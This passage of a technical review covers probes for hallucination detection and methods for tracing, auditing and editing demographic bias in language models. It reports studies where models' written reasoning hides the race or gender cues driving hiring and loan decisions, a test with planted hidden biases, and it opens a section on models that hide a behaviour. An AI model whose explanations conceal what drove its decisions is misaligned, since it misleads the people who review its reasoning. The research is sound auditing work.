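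The paper acknowledges this mismatch as a limit of the protocol rather than of sampling, so its finding that probes beat sampling should be given almost no weight. A fair test would count how many samples agree with the supplied answer. In the botanist example, Leipzig would score six out of ten and Halle one out of ten, so the score would depend on the answer as well as the question.

Lee and colleagues' comparison has the same flaw for INSIDE, a method based on the spread of activations across several samples, which averaged 0.565. They say they tested some methods outside the settings those methods were designed for. P(True) is a fairer comparison because the model is given the supplied answer. It averaged 0.660 but reached 0.812 on dialogue from HaluEval, without the thousands of labelled examples that the probe had.

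### Answers the model wrote itself

When a model generates its own answers, a probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token it reads. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, let Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B models answer freely and compared probes at different tokens. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the token that matters is "Hartford". A probe at the last token of the reply may miss most of the signal, because by then the model is describing the city.

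In Mistral's chat version, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 0.71 to 0.85. But other methods also improved when they focused on the same tokens:

| Detector, applied to the answer tokens | Mistral, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, maths | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
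| Lowest token score (logit) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The probe did best in every comparison, though on trivia with Llama it outperformed the token score by only 0.04. A developer also needs a way to find the answer tokens. Orgad and colleagues used another language model for this, which adds computation to a method that otherwise needs very little.

More recent results are lower. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) tested linear probes on Qwen3 models' answers to trivia, school maths and medical questions. The probes scored between 0.70 and 0.78 for the models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They read the second-last token rather than the answer itself, which may partly explain the lower scores.

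Mrykhin and Malykh improved on this by inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input, which changes the activations that the probe reads but not the model's weights. With the 32-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical questions. Training took longer than fitting an ordinary probe, up to about 27 hours.

Probes are therefore useful for detecting errors in a model's own answers, but their AUROC of 0.75 or 0.85 in this setting is far below the 0.997 they reached on supplied answers.

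### Reading a second model's hidden states

All the probes in the previous experiments need access to the model's weights. For a closed chatbot, a developer could instead run its finished answer through a different, open model and probe that model's activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) did this for answers based on documents, calling the open model an observer.

The observer reads the document, the question and the response without generating any text. The researchers average the observer's middle-layer activations over the response tokens, reduce the result to 512 numbers, and train a logistic regression probe to predict whether any part of the response lacks support. If a summary misstates the notice period in a tenancy agreement, the probe should flag the summary, whichever model wrote it.

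They trained the probe on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth and tested it on another 2,700. The F1 scores in the table reflect both missed hallucinations and false alarms at a fixed threshold, and higher scores are better.

| Detector | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5-3B whether the response is supported | 0.661 | 0.239 |
| LettuceDetect, large version (text only) | 0.864 | 0.792 |
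| Probe on Qwen2.5-3B | 0.879 | 0.738 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.894 | 0.763 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B averaged with LettuceDetect | 0.924 | 0.820 |

Rathmayr and colleagues emphasise that probing an observer's hidden states detected hallucinations better than asking the observer for a verdict. Across four observers, probes had AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.418 to 0.728 for direct questions. They conclude that the hidden states contain information missing from the verdict. However, the probes were trained on thousands of labelled responses, while the question was a single untuned prompt. Llama's AUROC of 0.418 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the prompt was a poor fit for that model.

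LettuceDetect is the more informative comparison because it learned from annotations in the same dataset and reads only text. The best probe scored 0.030 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.045, but LettuceDetect had the better F1. LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters, compared with 14 billion for the observer. The probe and LettuceDetect seem to catch different errors, since averaging their scores worked better than using either one alone. The probe's advantage was largest on summaries, where it scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect scored 0.746.

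The overall AUROC somewhat overstates how well the detectors work. The six models that wrote the responses hallucinated at very different rates, from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral-7B, so a detector can raise its AUROC just by giving higher scores to responses from models that hallucinate more often. The best probe's AUROC was 0.857 when measured separately for each model and then averaged.

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) probed an observer model, rather than the model that wrote the response, to detect statements that a document didn't support. Their linear probe beat other methods by 5 to 27 points, and steering along the probe's direction changed how often the generating model hallucinated. This study predates the one by Rathmayr and colleagues, who write that they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the response.

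### Why the two RAGTruth results differ

*PARALLAX* and *Grounding Probes* both trained linear classifiers on hidden states and tested them on RAGTruth, but *PARALLAX* got about 0.47 and *Grounding Probes* almost 0.90. The most obvious difference is the amount of training data. *PARALLAX* had 400 labelled responses, and DRIFT represents each one with 49,164 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, a classifier can easily fit patterns that don't recur in the test set.

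Rathmayr and colleagues saw a probe overfit even with 15,090 responses. The probe used all 5,120 numbers in the largest observer's activations and reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the activations to 512 numbers raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and stronger regularisation worked about as well.

SAPLMA is also at a disadvantage because it reads only the last token, where one false sentence in the middle of a summary may leave little trace. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared positions on a smaller training set of 5,000, the second-last token gave AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 and the average over the whole response gave 0.73 to 0.80.

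There is also some doubt about which responses the probes in *PARALLAX* were applied to. RAGTruth's labels are for responses from six models released by 2023, which don't include Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama processed those responses, Hussain and Kantarcioglu were already using it as an observer of other models' text, so the difference in results can't be due to whose activations they probed. If Llama wrote new responses, as the paper's description implies, the old labels wouldn't match them and scores near chance would be unsurprising.

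Fitting a Grounding Probe to the same 400 responses would help separate these explanations. Activation-based detection can still work on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues also cite earlier scores of 0.80 to 0.86 on parts of the benchmark from methods that read the generating model's own activations, including 0.803 for SAPLMA.

### Whether a model has private knowledge of its errors

If a second model's activations reveal an error, the generating model may have had no special access to it. This isn't surprising for answers based on a document, because anyone with the document can find the error. For example, a reader can check a stated notice period against the tenancy agreement. *Grounding Probes* didn't probe the generating model's own activations, so it can't show what they would have added.

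Invented facts are a better test of private knowledge. The work on familiar and unfamiliar names suggests that the hidden states of the model that wrote "Leipzig" might contain some trace of a failed attempt to recall the botanist, which another model could not access. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an advantage in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

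Researchers trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question. Some probes used the model's own activations and others used another model's. On complete test sets, the probes that used the model's own activations generally did no better than the others. A probe can do well on such a test by estimating how hard the question is, which any competent model's activations may reveal.

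The models were also both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so information about whether Gemma will succeed is a good guide to whether Llama will. To remove this overlap, the researchers kept the same probes but scored them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had none on maths questions.

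The 5% gain is evidence that models have some private information about factual recall, but developers shouldn't expect the same gain in ordinary use. On these questions, any information in Gemma's activations about its own success is misleading about Llama's, which puts the outside probe at a disadvantage it wouldn't ordinarily have. All the probes also did considerably worse on these questions than on the complete sets.

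A detector may benefit more from reading a larger model's activations than from reading those of the model that wrote the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh trained each detector on its own model's trivia answers, then tested it on answers from that model and others. Detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, perhaps partly because they had trained on such answers. But for any given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one based on the largest model, Qwen3-32B.

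A second model is especially useful for detecting errors that the first one repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that existing detectors, including probes, did poorly on these errors. But different models rarely share them. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept repeating its mistake. Adding a probe on a second model improved detection substantially, even when that model had only 3 billion parameters.

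### New tasks and long answers

A detector has limited value if it works only on questions like those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred between tasks that require similar skills, such as recalling facts, but not between tasks that require different skills, such as answering trivia questions and judging the sentiment of film reviews. On unfamiliar tasks, the probes were no better than token scores, which need no training. They concluded that models have several separate signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

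Later results mostly agree. Lee and colleagues found that the directions separating right from wrong answers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.12 across datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. Linear probes scored 0.51 to 0.57, and probes with the added input vectors scored 0.52 to 0.63.

A detector can also do worse than chance on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on medical questions and tested it on HaluBench, its AUROC was 0.327, which means it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. Training it on HaluEval instead gave an AUROC of 0.725 on HaluBench.

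Grounding Probes transferred better to some tasks than others. With no further training, they scored 0.837 to 0.943 on questions from HaluEval, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries. The scores on questions may overstate how well the probes detect hallucinations, because the wording of HaluEval's answers reveals so much about which ones are hallucinated.

If two of the thirty names and dates in a long biography are wrong, a single score for the whole text doesn't show which two. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso and colleagues therefore scored each entity, such as a person or a date, as supported or hallucinated. They trained their probes on a mixture of long answers and short trivia answers, so that the probes could learn from text containing both correct and invented details.

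Obeso and colleagues tested the probes on 2,000 further prompts requiring long answers, and on long medical answers and mathematical solutions, neither of which appeared in training. The maths test is more demanding because a faulty calculation has no invented entity to flag. They scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which requires a control for length because a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score and may also be more likely to go wrong.

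### Which detector to use

The best choice depends on what the developer can access and on whether labelled answers are available.

| Access | Labels | Best-supported detector | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | Asking the model or comparing samples, with no clear winner | One short reply, or about five to ten full ones |
| Token probabilities | None | Probability of the tokens that state the answer | Finding those tokens |
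| Weights | From the same task | Probe at the answer tokens | Finding those tokens, then almost nothing |
| Text and a source document | Thousands | Text detector averaged with a probe on an observer | One pass through each model |

Labels matter more than access to the weights. Without labels, most activation-based methods in *PARALLAX* did little better than guessing, and a developer would probably do as well using token probabilities or asking the model directly. An observer who has labels can extend probing to closed models. The number of labels needed varies widely. DRIFT and SAPLMA nearly reached their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 examples, but 400 were apparently not enough for RAGTruth.

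Sampling is slow, which is a drawback when a service has to check every answer. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 81 milliseconds per response for LettuceDetect and 60 to 198 milliseconds for their observers, while generating ten new answers from a large model can take many seconds. The delay hardly matters for occasional checks on a closed model, such as a journalist verifying one date, and sampling needs no preparation. It won't catch an error that the model always repeats, so it makes sense to also ask a different model.

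Any detector also needs a threshold suited to the model it monitors. On GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in about 10% of responses, the best Grounding Probe had an F1 of only about 0.40, compared with 0.76 over all six models. A team that adopts a published probe should therefore label a few hundred of its own model's answers to set the threshold and check that the probe still works on the new task.

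## Tracing and removing demographic bias inside a model

Unlike an invented birthplace, a bias can't be detected from a single output. Researchers who study the internals of a biased model therefore start with a black-box measurement, changing only the name, race or gender in many prompts and comparing the model's decisions.

### Paired prompts

Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés twice, once under the name Daniel and once under the name Danielle. It accepts only the Danielle version of 40 résumés and only the Daniel version of 15. The gap in acceptance rates is (40 − 15)/1,000, or 2.5 percentage points in Danielle's favour.

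To rule out chance, researchers commonly use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the decision changed. If the name made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly. The test statistic is

(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4

and chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 only about 5% of the time. If the decision had changed for 775 résumés, 400 in Danielle's favour and 375 in Daniel's, the gap would still be 2.5 points but the statistic would be only 0.8. That model would be erratic, with little evidence that it was biased.

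A clear result shows that the name caused the gap, because the investigator changed only the name. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that a model can process both versions of a sentence, whereas in medicine nobody can observe how a patient given one drug would have fared on another.

The test doesn't show why the name mattered, since a name can suggest age, class or religion as well as gender. It also doesn't show whether another cue, such as membership of a women's sports club, would have the same effect, or how to remove the effect. An internal analysis is useful if it answers one of these questions better than further prompts would.

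### Causal mediation

Vig and colleagues wanted to find the parts of a model through which gender bias passes. They studied GPT-2, an early family of language models, using sentences such as "The nurse said that", and measured the ratio

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

In their example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y is about 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and y rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

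total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

To find out how much of this passes through one component, such as an attention head or a group of neurons, the researchers split the change in two:

indirect effect = y(nurse, component set to its "man" value) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, component kept at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse) − 1

Measuring the indirect effect is a form of activation patching. If giving a group of neurons their "man" values raises y for the nurse sentence from 0.14 to 1.4, the indirect effect is 1.4/0.14 − 1 = 9. If keeping those neurons at their "nurse" values in the sentence about the man lowers y from 13.1 to 11.9, the direct effect is 11.9/0.14 − 1 = 84. The sum is 93, close to the total effect of 92.6. The two effects don't have to add up to the total in a nonlinear model, but they roughly did for GPT-2's attention heads.

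The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching ten attention heads had as large an effect as patching all 144. The researchers measured this on sentences where "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a nurse or a farmer. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers, and one attended to the worker stereotypically associated with the pronoun. The ten heads don't necessarily account for everything, because many of the others reduced the effect, and the contributions of the remaining heads can partly cancel out.

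For sentences like the one about the nurse, about 4% of the neurons were enough, mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer. In the same GPT-2 model, the separate effects of all the neurons added up to only 4.0, whereas patching them together had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed almost all of the effect. The pattern in early layers did not appear in the same form in the five other models tested.

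The total effect is an imperfect measure of bias, because the model should expect "he" after "the man said that". Even if the model gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the total effect would be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. So some of the components that Vig and colleagues found may only handle ordinary grammar. Removing them could make a model worse at choosing pronouns without making its decisions fairer.

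### Removing features from an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) located a bias and then removed it. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could label every biography correctly by detecting gender and ignoring the job.

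SHIFT is designed for cases where nobody has examples of male nurses or female professors to correct the classifier with. It uses gradients to estimate which SAE features contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. A person then looks at the texts that activate each feature and decides whether it is relevant to the job. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero. They can then retrain the classifier on the same biased data. Of the 67 features they found, they judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.

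They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The numbers below are percentages. The second column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which should be about 50% if the classifier doesn't use gender. The last column shows its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
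|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by how closely its activations match a list of chosen concepts, did worse than SHIFT. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The most useful controls are the two that remove 55 components chosen using gender labels, which SHIFT didn't have. Removing neurons this way worked much less well than SHIFT, and removing features worked no better than SHIFT, where a person chooses what to remove, so the features' readable descriptions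 helped.

The test is less convincing evidence that SHIFT can reveal an unknown bias, because Marks and colleagues designed the data so that gender was the shortcut and knew what to look for when they judged the features. They also did not compare SHIFT with deleting names, pronouns and words such as "husband" from the biographies before training, which an engineer who suspected a gender shortcut could do. If that worked as well, SHIFT would be better only for shortcuts that nobody suspects or that are hard to delete.

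Later researchers have used the experiment as a benchmark. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the human judgement and scores an SAE by how much of the lost accuracy it recovers:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

With the table's figures, this formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, for SHIFT and about 0.44 for removing neurons. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the profession test with a faster method of choosing features, and reports that this method needs fewer features than SHIFT. In all these studies, researchers edited a classifier they had trained on top of a language model, so the results don't show whether similar edits can change a chat model's own decisions.

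### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied demographic bias in hiring. They gave chat models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest explained why favouring any group is unfair.

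With these simple prompts, the average gaps were small, as in earlier studies where such instructions appeared to solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's page, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended interviewing Black candidates more often than white candidates with the same résumés, by an average of 7 to 9 percentage points. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

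The cause of the preference is still unclear. A passage about diversity on Meta's page doesn't seem to fully explain it, because the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted that passage, and they also appeared with text from Palantir. Because every prompt contained an instruction against bias, the experiment can't show whether the instructions reduced the gaps, had no effect or helped to cause them. Testing prompts with the company details but no such instruction would distinguish these possibilities.

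The wording of the instruction made a large difference. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap was 4 points with an instruction that explicitly ruled out discriminating in favour of disadvantaged groups, but 13 to 15 points with the other three, including the long explanation, which also warned against favouring any group. An employer could test all four instructions and pick the best, but would have to repeat the test for each model, and perhaps whenever the job description changed.

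### What the written reasoning leaves out

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before deciding reduced the gaps. Karvonen and Marks report no measurable racial bias here, although their detailed results still show an average gap of nearly 4 points for GPT-4o. When they also told the models to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, the average gaps returned to between 5 and 8 points. They had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because the newer model rejected almost everyone.

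The reasoning gave no sign of the bias. The researchers searched the explanations for words related to race and gender and had GPT-4o read them, but neither method found any that mentioned either attribute. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning under a less selective instruction, which produced a gap of 10 to 11 points in favour of Black and female candidates. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

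One of these résumés belonged to someone with a long career in military IT. The model praised the candidate's experience and leadership and recommended an interview when the résumé had a Black woman's name, but rejected the same résumé when it had a white man's name, partly because of the government background and outdated format. It had mentioned both concerns about the woman too, but treated them as minor. A reviewer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object.

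Reading the model's reasoning was therefore useless for detecting bias here, but paired prompts, another black-box method, found the bias easily. Karvonen and Marks also looked inside the models for race and gender features that affected the decision in simple prompts, to predict which models would become biased in realistic ones. They saw a suggestive correlation, but they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. A similar attempt to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

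### Editing the race and gender directions

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They computed the average activations for each group in a separate set of artificial decision prompts, took the difference between the averages, and rescaled it to get a direction u of length 1. They did this for both race and gender at every layer. For each direction they also computed b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. The edit to an activation h is

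h′ = h − (h·u − b) u

Suppose the average projection is 3 for white candidates and 7 for Black candidates, so b is 5. Projections of 2 and 8 would both become 5, and the model could no longer use that direction to distinguish candidates. Deleting the direction would instead set the projection to 0, well outside the usual range for either group. That may be why deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early trials.

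The table shows the results with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favours Black candidates. The gaps and the MMLU changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap before editing | Race gap after | Candidates accepted before (%) | Accepted after (%) | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 39.7 | 32.9 | −0.1 |
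| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 53.5 | 67.0 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 83.1 | 86.7 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 | −0.5 |

The edit also worked when the prompt included text from General Motors and a demand for top candidates. Another test removed the names and signalled race through a college alumni network. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by an average of nearly 8 points. After the edit, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1 to 2 points. The researchers had derived the directions from prompts that didn't use colleges to signal race, so the models probably represent names and colleges in a similar way when they signal race. Paired prompts alone could show that both cues affect the outcome,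 but not that one edit would neutralise both.

The remaining bias is somewhat larger than the averages suggest, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Karvonen and Marks report that bias always fell below 2.5%, which is true of the averages but not of every instruction. With one instruction, editing Gemma-3 12B widened the gender gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it turned a 0.5-point gap in favour of women into a 3.2-point gap in favour of men. Some of this may be chance, because there were only 111 résumés.

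The edit also changed the overall share of candidates that some models accepted. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the results for Gemma-3 12B. With the shortest instruction, it accepted 43% of white candidates and 56% of Black candidates before the edit, and 72% and 73% after it. Removing a racial preference should bring the two rates together, but it doesn't obviously explain why both rose so far above 56%. The edit must have affected something else, perhaps because the directions also carry information about how suitable a candidate seems. An employer who wanted to interview half the applicants would have to adjust the model again.

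Karvonen and Marks don't report a control that edits along random directions, which would have helped to show how much of the improvement is specific to race and gender. They also don't compare the edit with simple black-box remedies, which require no access to activations. If the bias comes from names and pronouns, an employer can remove them before giving the résumé to the model. She can also run each résumé under several names and average the decisions, so that the original name has no effect. The edit is more useful for cues that can't be removed without losing relevant information, such as a college or a professional society.

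### Auditing a model by steering it

The same kind of direction can also measure bias. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) argue that auditors who only change words may miss a bias, because race and gender affect text in more ways than anyone can list. They remove explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompt and vary it inside the model instead:

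h′ = h − ρ v̂ + λ v

Here v is a steering vector for gender or race, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. Subtracting ρ v̂ moves the activation to a neutral point, and λ runs from −1 (the male or white end) to 1 (the female or Black end). The researchers record the model's decision at each value of λ and fit a straight line, whose slope is the bias score.

The tests covered four tasks and open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Steering and ordinary prompt audits both showed little bias in most models on university admissions and medical exam questions. The medical questions excluded cases where sex could affect the right answer, and most models' accuracy differed by less than 1 point between groups. However, accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a limited measure of clinical bias, because a model could score equally well on both groups and still give them different advice in a consultation.

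The methods' results differed more on credit scoring, where the models judged whether each of 1,000 loan applicants was a bad risk. In the table, a negative score means the model rates women as bad risks less often than it does men. The last two columns come from a further black-box test, in which Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names chosen using US birth records.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Names given almost only to one sex | Names at least 90% one sex |
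|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

Changing the stated gender made almost no difference for Llama, although steering suggested a sizeable bias. Tests with strongly gendered names then showed a gap nearly as large as the steering score. For Fin-Llama3, a version of Llama adapted for finance, the tests with names also agreed with steering on the direction of the bias. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering had detected a real risk that the standard audit missed.

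This is good evidence that steering can point auditors towards a bias, but the confirmation came from a black-box test. An auditor who had started with strongly gendered names would have found the same bias without access to the model's activations. The agreement also depends on a narrow choice of names. Llama's gap falls from 4.26 to 1.26 points when the test includes all names that are at least 90% one sex, although most people would read those names as clearly male or female.

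### Whether steering finds a bias or creates one

A steering vector can push a model into a state that no real applicant would produce. A model that ignores gender in ordinary use might still change its decision when steered this way, so the bias score depends on how the steering range compares with real inputs. Suppose women's names typically put Llama's activations at λ = 0.1 and men's at λ = −0.1. With a slope of −5.11, the expected gap is 0.2 × −5.11, or about −1 point. If the names instead reached 0.4 and −0.4, the gap would be about −4 points. The same slope could therefore fit both of Llama's name results.

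Cyberey and colleagues scaled the gender vector in the table using sentences about gender stereotypes that ChatGPT wrote, not loan applications, and they acknowledge that these sentences may not represent what an auditor would test. They also measured where first names fall along the vector, and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of girls among babies given each name. Multiplying the slope by the typical distance between men's and women's names along the vector would turn the score into a prediction about real applicants, which an auditor could then test with paired prompts.

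The conflict is harder to resolve for judicial decisions. The models read a defendant's statement, written in either African American Language or mainstream white English, and had to convict or acquit based only on that statement. The table shows differences in conviction rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean more convictions at the Black end of the scale, for the defendant who used African American Language, or for the defendant described as Black.

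| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, vector from racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal model) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering vectors agree on direction while the two prompt audits give very different results. They suggest that the models often associate a piece of dialect with a different group from the one it is labelled with, which could explain why the prompt audits differ. This doesn't explain why the steering results contradict those of the audit in which the prompt states the defendant's race. In that audit, all four models convicted defendants less often when the prompt described them as Black, and they would do the same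 in use if a case file mentioned race.

The models may have learned in training to be cautious when a prompt mentions race, while their underlying associations have the opposite effect. Steering might reveal those associations without triggering the caution. In that case, both measurements would be valid, and the steering results would show what could happen when race is only implied. Alternatively, the vectors may partly represent informal speech or some other quality that the models associate with guilt. The consistent direction of the effect doesn't rule this out, because both vectors could contain the same unwanted component. For Saul-7B, one vector also gives a score four times as high as the other.

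To check for side effects, Cyberey and colleagues measured how much the other details in a credit application affected the decision. Steering barely changed the importance of credit history, savings or employment, and changed it less than adding names did. The small scores on admissions and medicine also show that steering doesn't produce a large bias in every task. But these checks can't show that the vector represents race alone. An auditor should also be reluctant to report a bias that no realistic prompt can reproduce.

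### Automated searches for unmentioned biases

Paired prompts test only the attributes an investigator thinks to change, but a language model can propose others, which weakens one apparent advantage of internal methods. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Biases in the Blind Spot* to search for biases that a model's reasoning doesn't mention. They build on earlier evidence, including work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), that written reasoning can fail to reflect how a model reached its answer.

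Their pipeline uses only text. A language model reads 30 typical inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, it writes one version of an application that adds or strengthens the attribute and another that removes it. The pipeline discards attributes whose versions differ in other ways. The model under study then decides on both versions, and the pipeline applies McNemar's test to the paired decisions. The pipeline drops any attribute that the model under study cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision flipped.

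Testing many attributes would produce false alarms by chance, so the pipeline divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of attributes. With 50 attributes, each must be significant at the 0.1% level. The pipeline starts with a few hundred applications and adds more only for attributes that still look promising, which costs about a third less than testing every attribute in full.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven models and three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. For hiring, they used Karvonen and Marks's résumés. The pipeline found that five models favoured women and five favoured Black-sounding names without mentioning it. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than many of those Karvonen and Marks found. Across all three tasks, every gender bias it detected favoured women, and every race or ethnicity bias favoured minorities.

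The search also found biases that an audit limited to race and gender would miss. One model preferred job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally, and three models favoured applicants with better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped. In one pair of applications, it treated the same ratio of debt to income as a serious problem for one applicant and as acceptable for the other.

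To test the pipeline's accuracy, the researchers instructed Gemma-3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes without mentioning them. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 planted biases and identified the direction of each one it found. It also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly. This is a fairly easy test, because an instruction in the prompt may produce a stronger and more consistent bias than training does. In five runs on loans with Gemma-3 12B, the pipeline found a gender bias every time and a preference for good English four times.

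A model with no unmentioned bias can still be unfair. Grok 4.1 Fast had none in admissions, largely because it often discussed applicants' likely race and sometimes counted diversity in their favour. The pipeline also treats an attribute as mentioned when the model dismisses it, as Grok sometimes did when it noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the loan. If the background affected the decision anyway, the filter would discard a case in which the model's explanation was misleading. An auditor who cares about fairness should therefore look at every significant gap, whether or not the model mentioned the attribute.

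The pipeline can still miss an attribute if its language model never proposes it. SAE features might suggest some of the missed attributes, as they do for classifiers in SHIFT, but neither study compares the two approaches on the same decisions with the same budget. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't trace how a bias arises inside a model, and they cite Karvonen and Marks's edits as evidence that representations of race and gender can cause such gaps.

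The pipeline would also be a good test of those edits. Karvonen and Marks measured the gaps they had set out to remove, along with acceptance rates and general knowledge, but an edited model might have started to rely more on an attribute that nobody checked, such as writing style or English proficiency. Running the pipeline before and after the edit would show whether the model had become fairer overall or had only lost the two targeted biases.

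## Investigators with and without interpretability tools

A fair test of an interpretability tool gives the same investigator the same task twice, once with the tool and once without it. The tool's value is

value = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Researchers usually give the investigation to an agent, a language model that chooses its own next step. An agent can repeat an investigation many times without remembering earlier attempts, whereas a human team can't start fresh once it knows the answer. The result depends on the agent as well as the tool, because an agent can ignore or misread accurate information.

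### Fifty-six models that hide a behaviour

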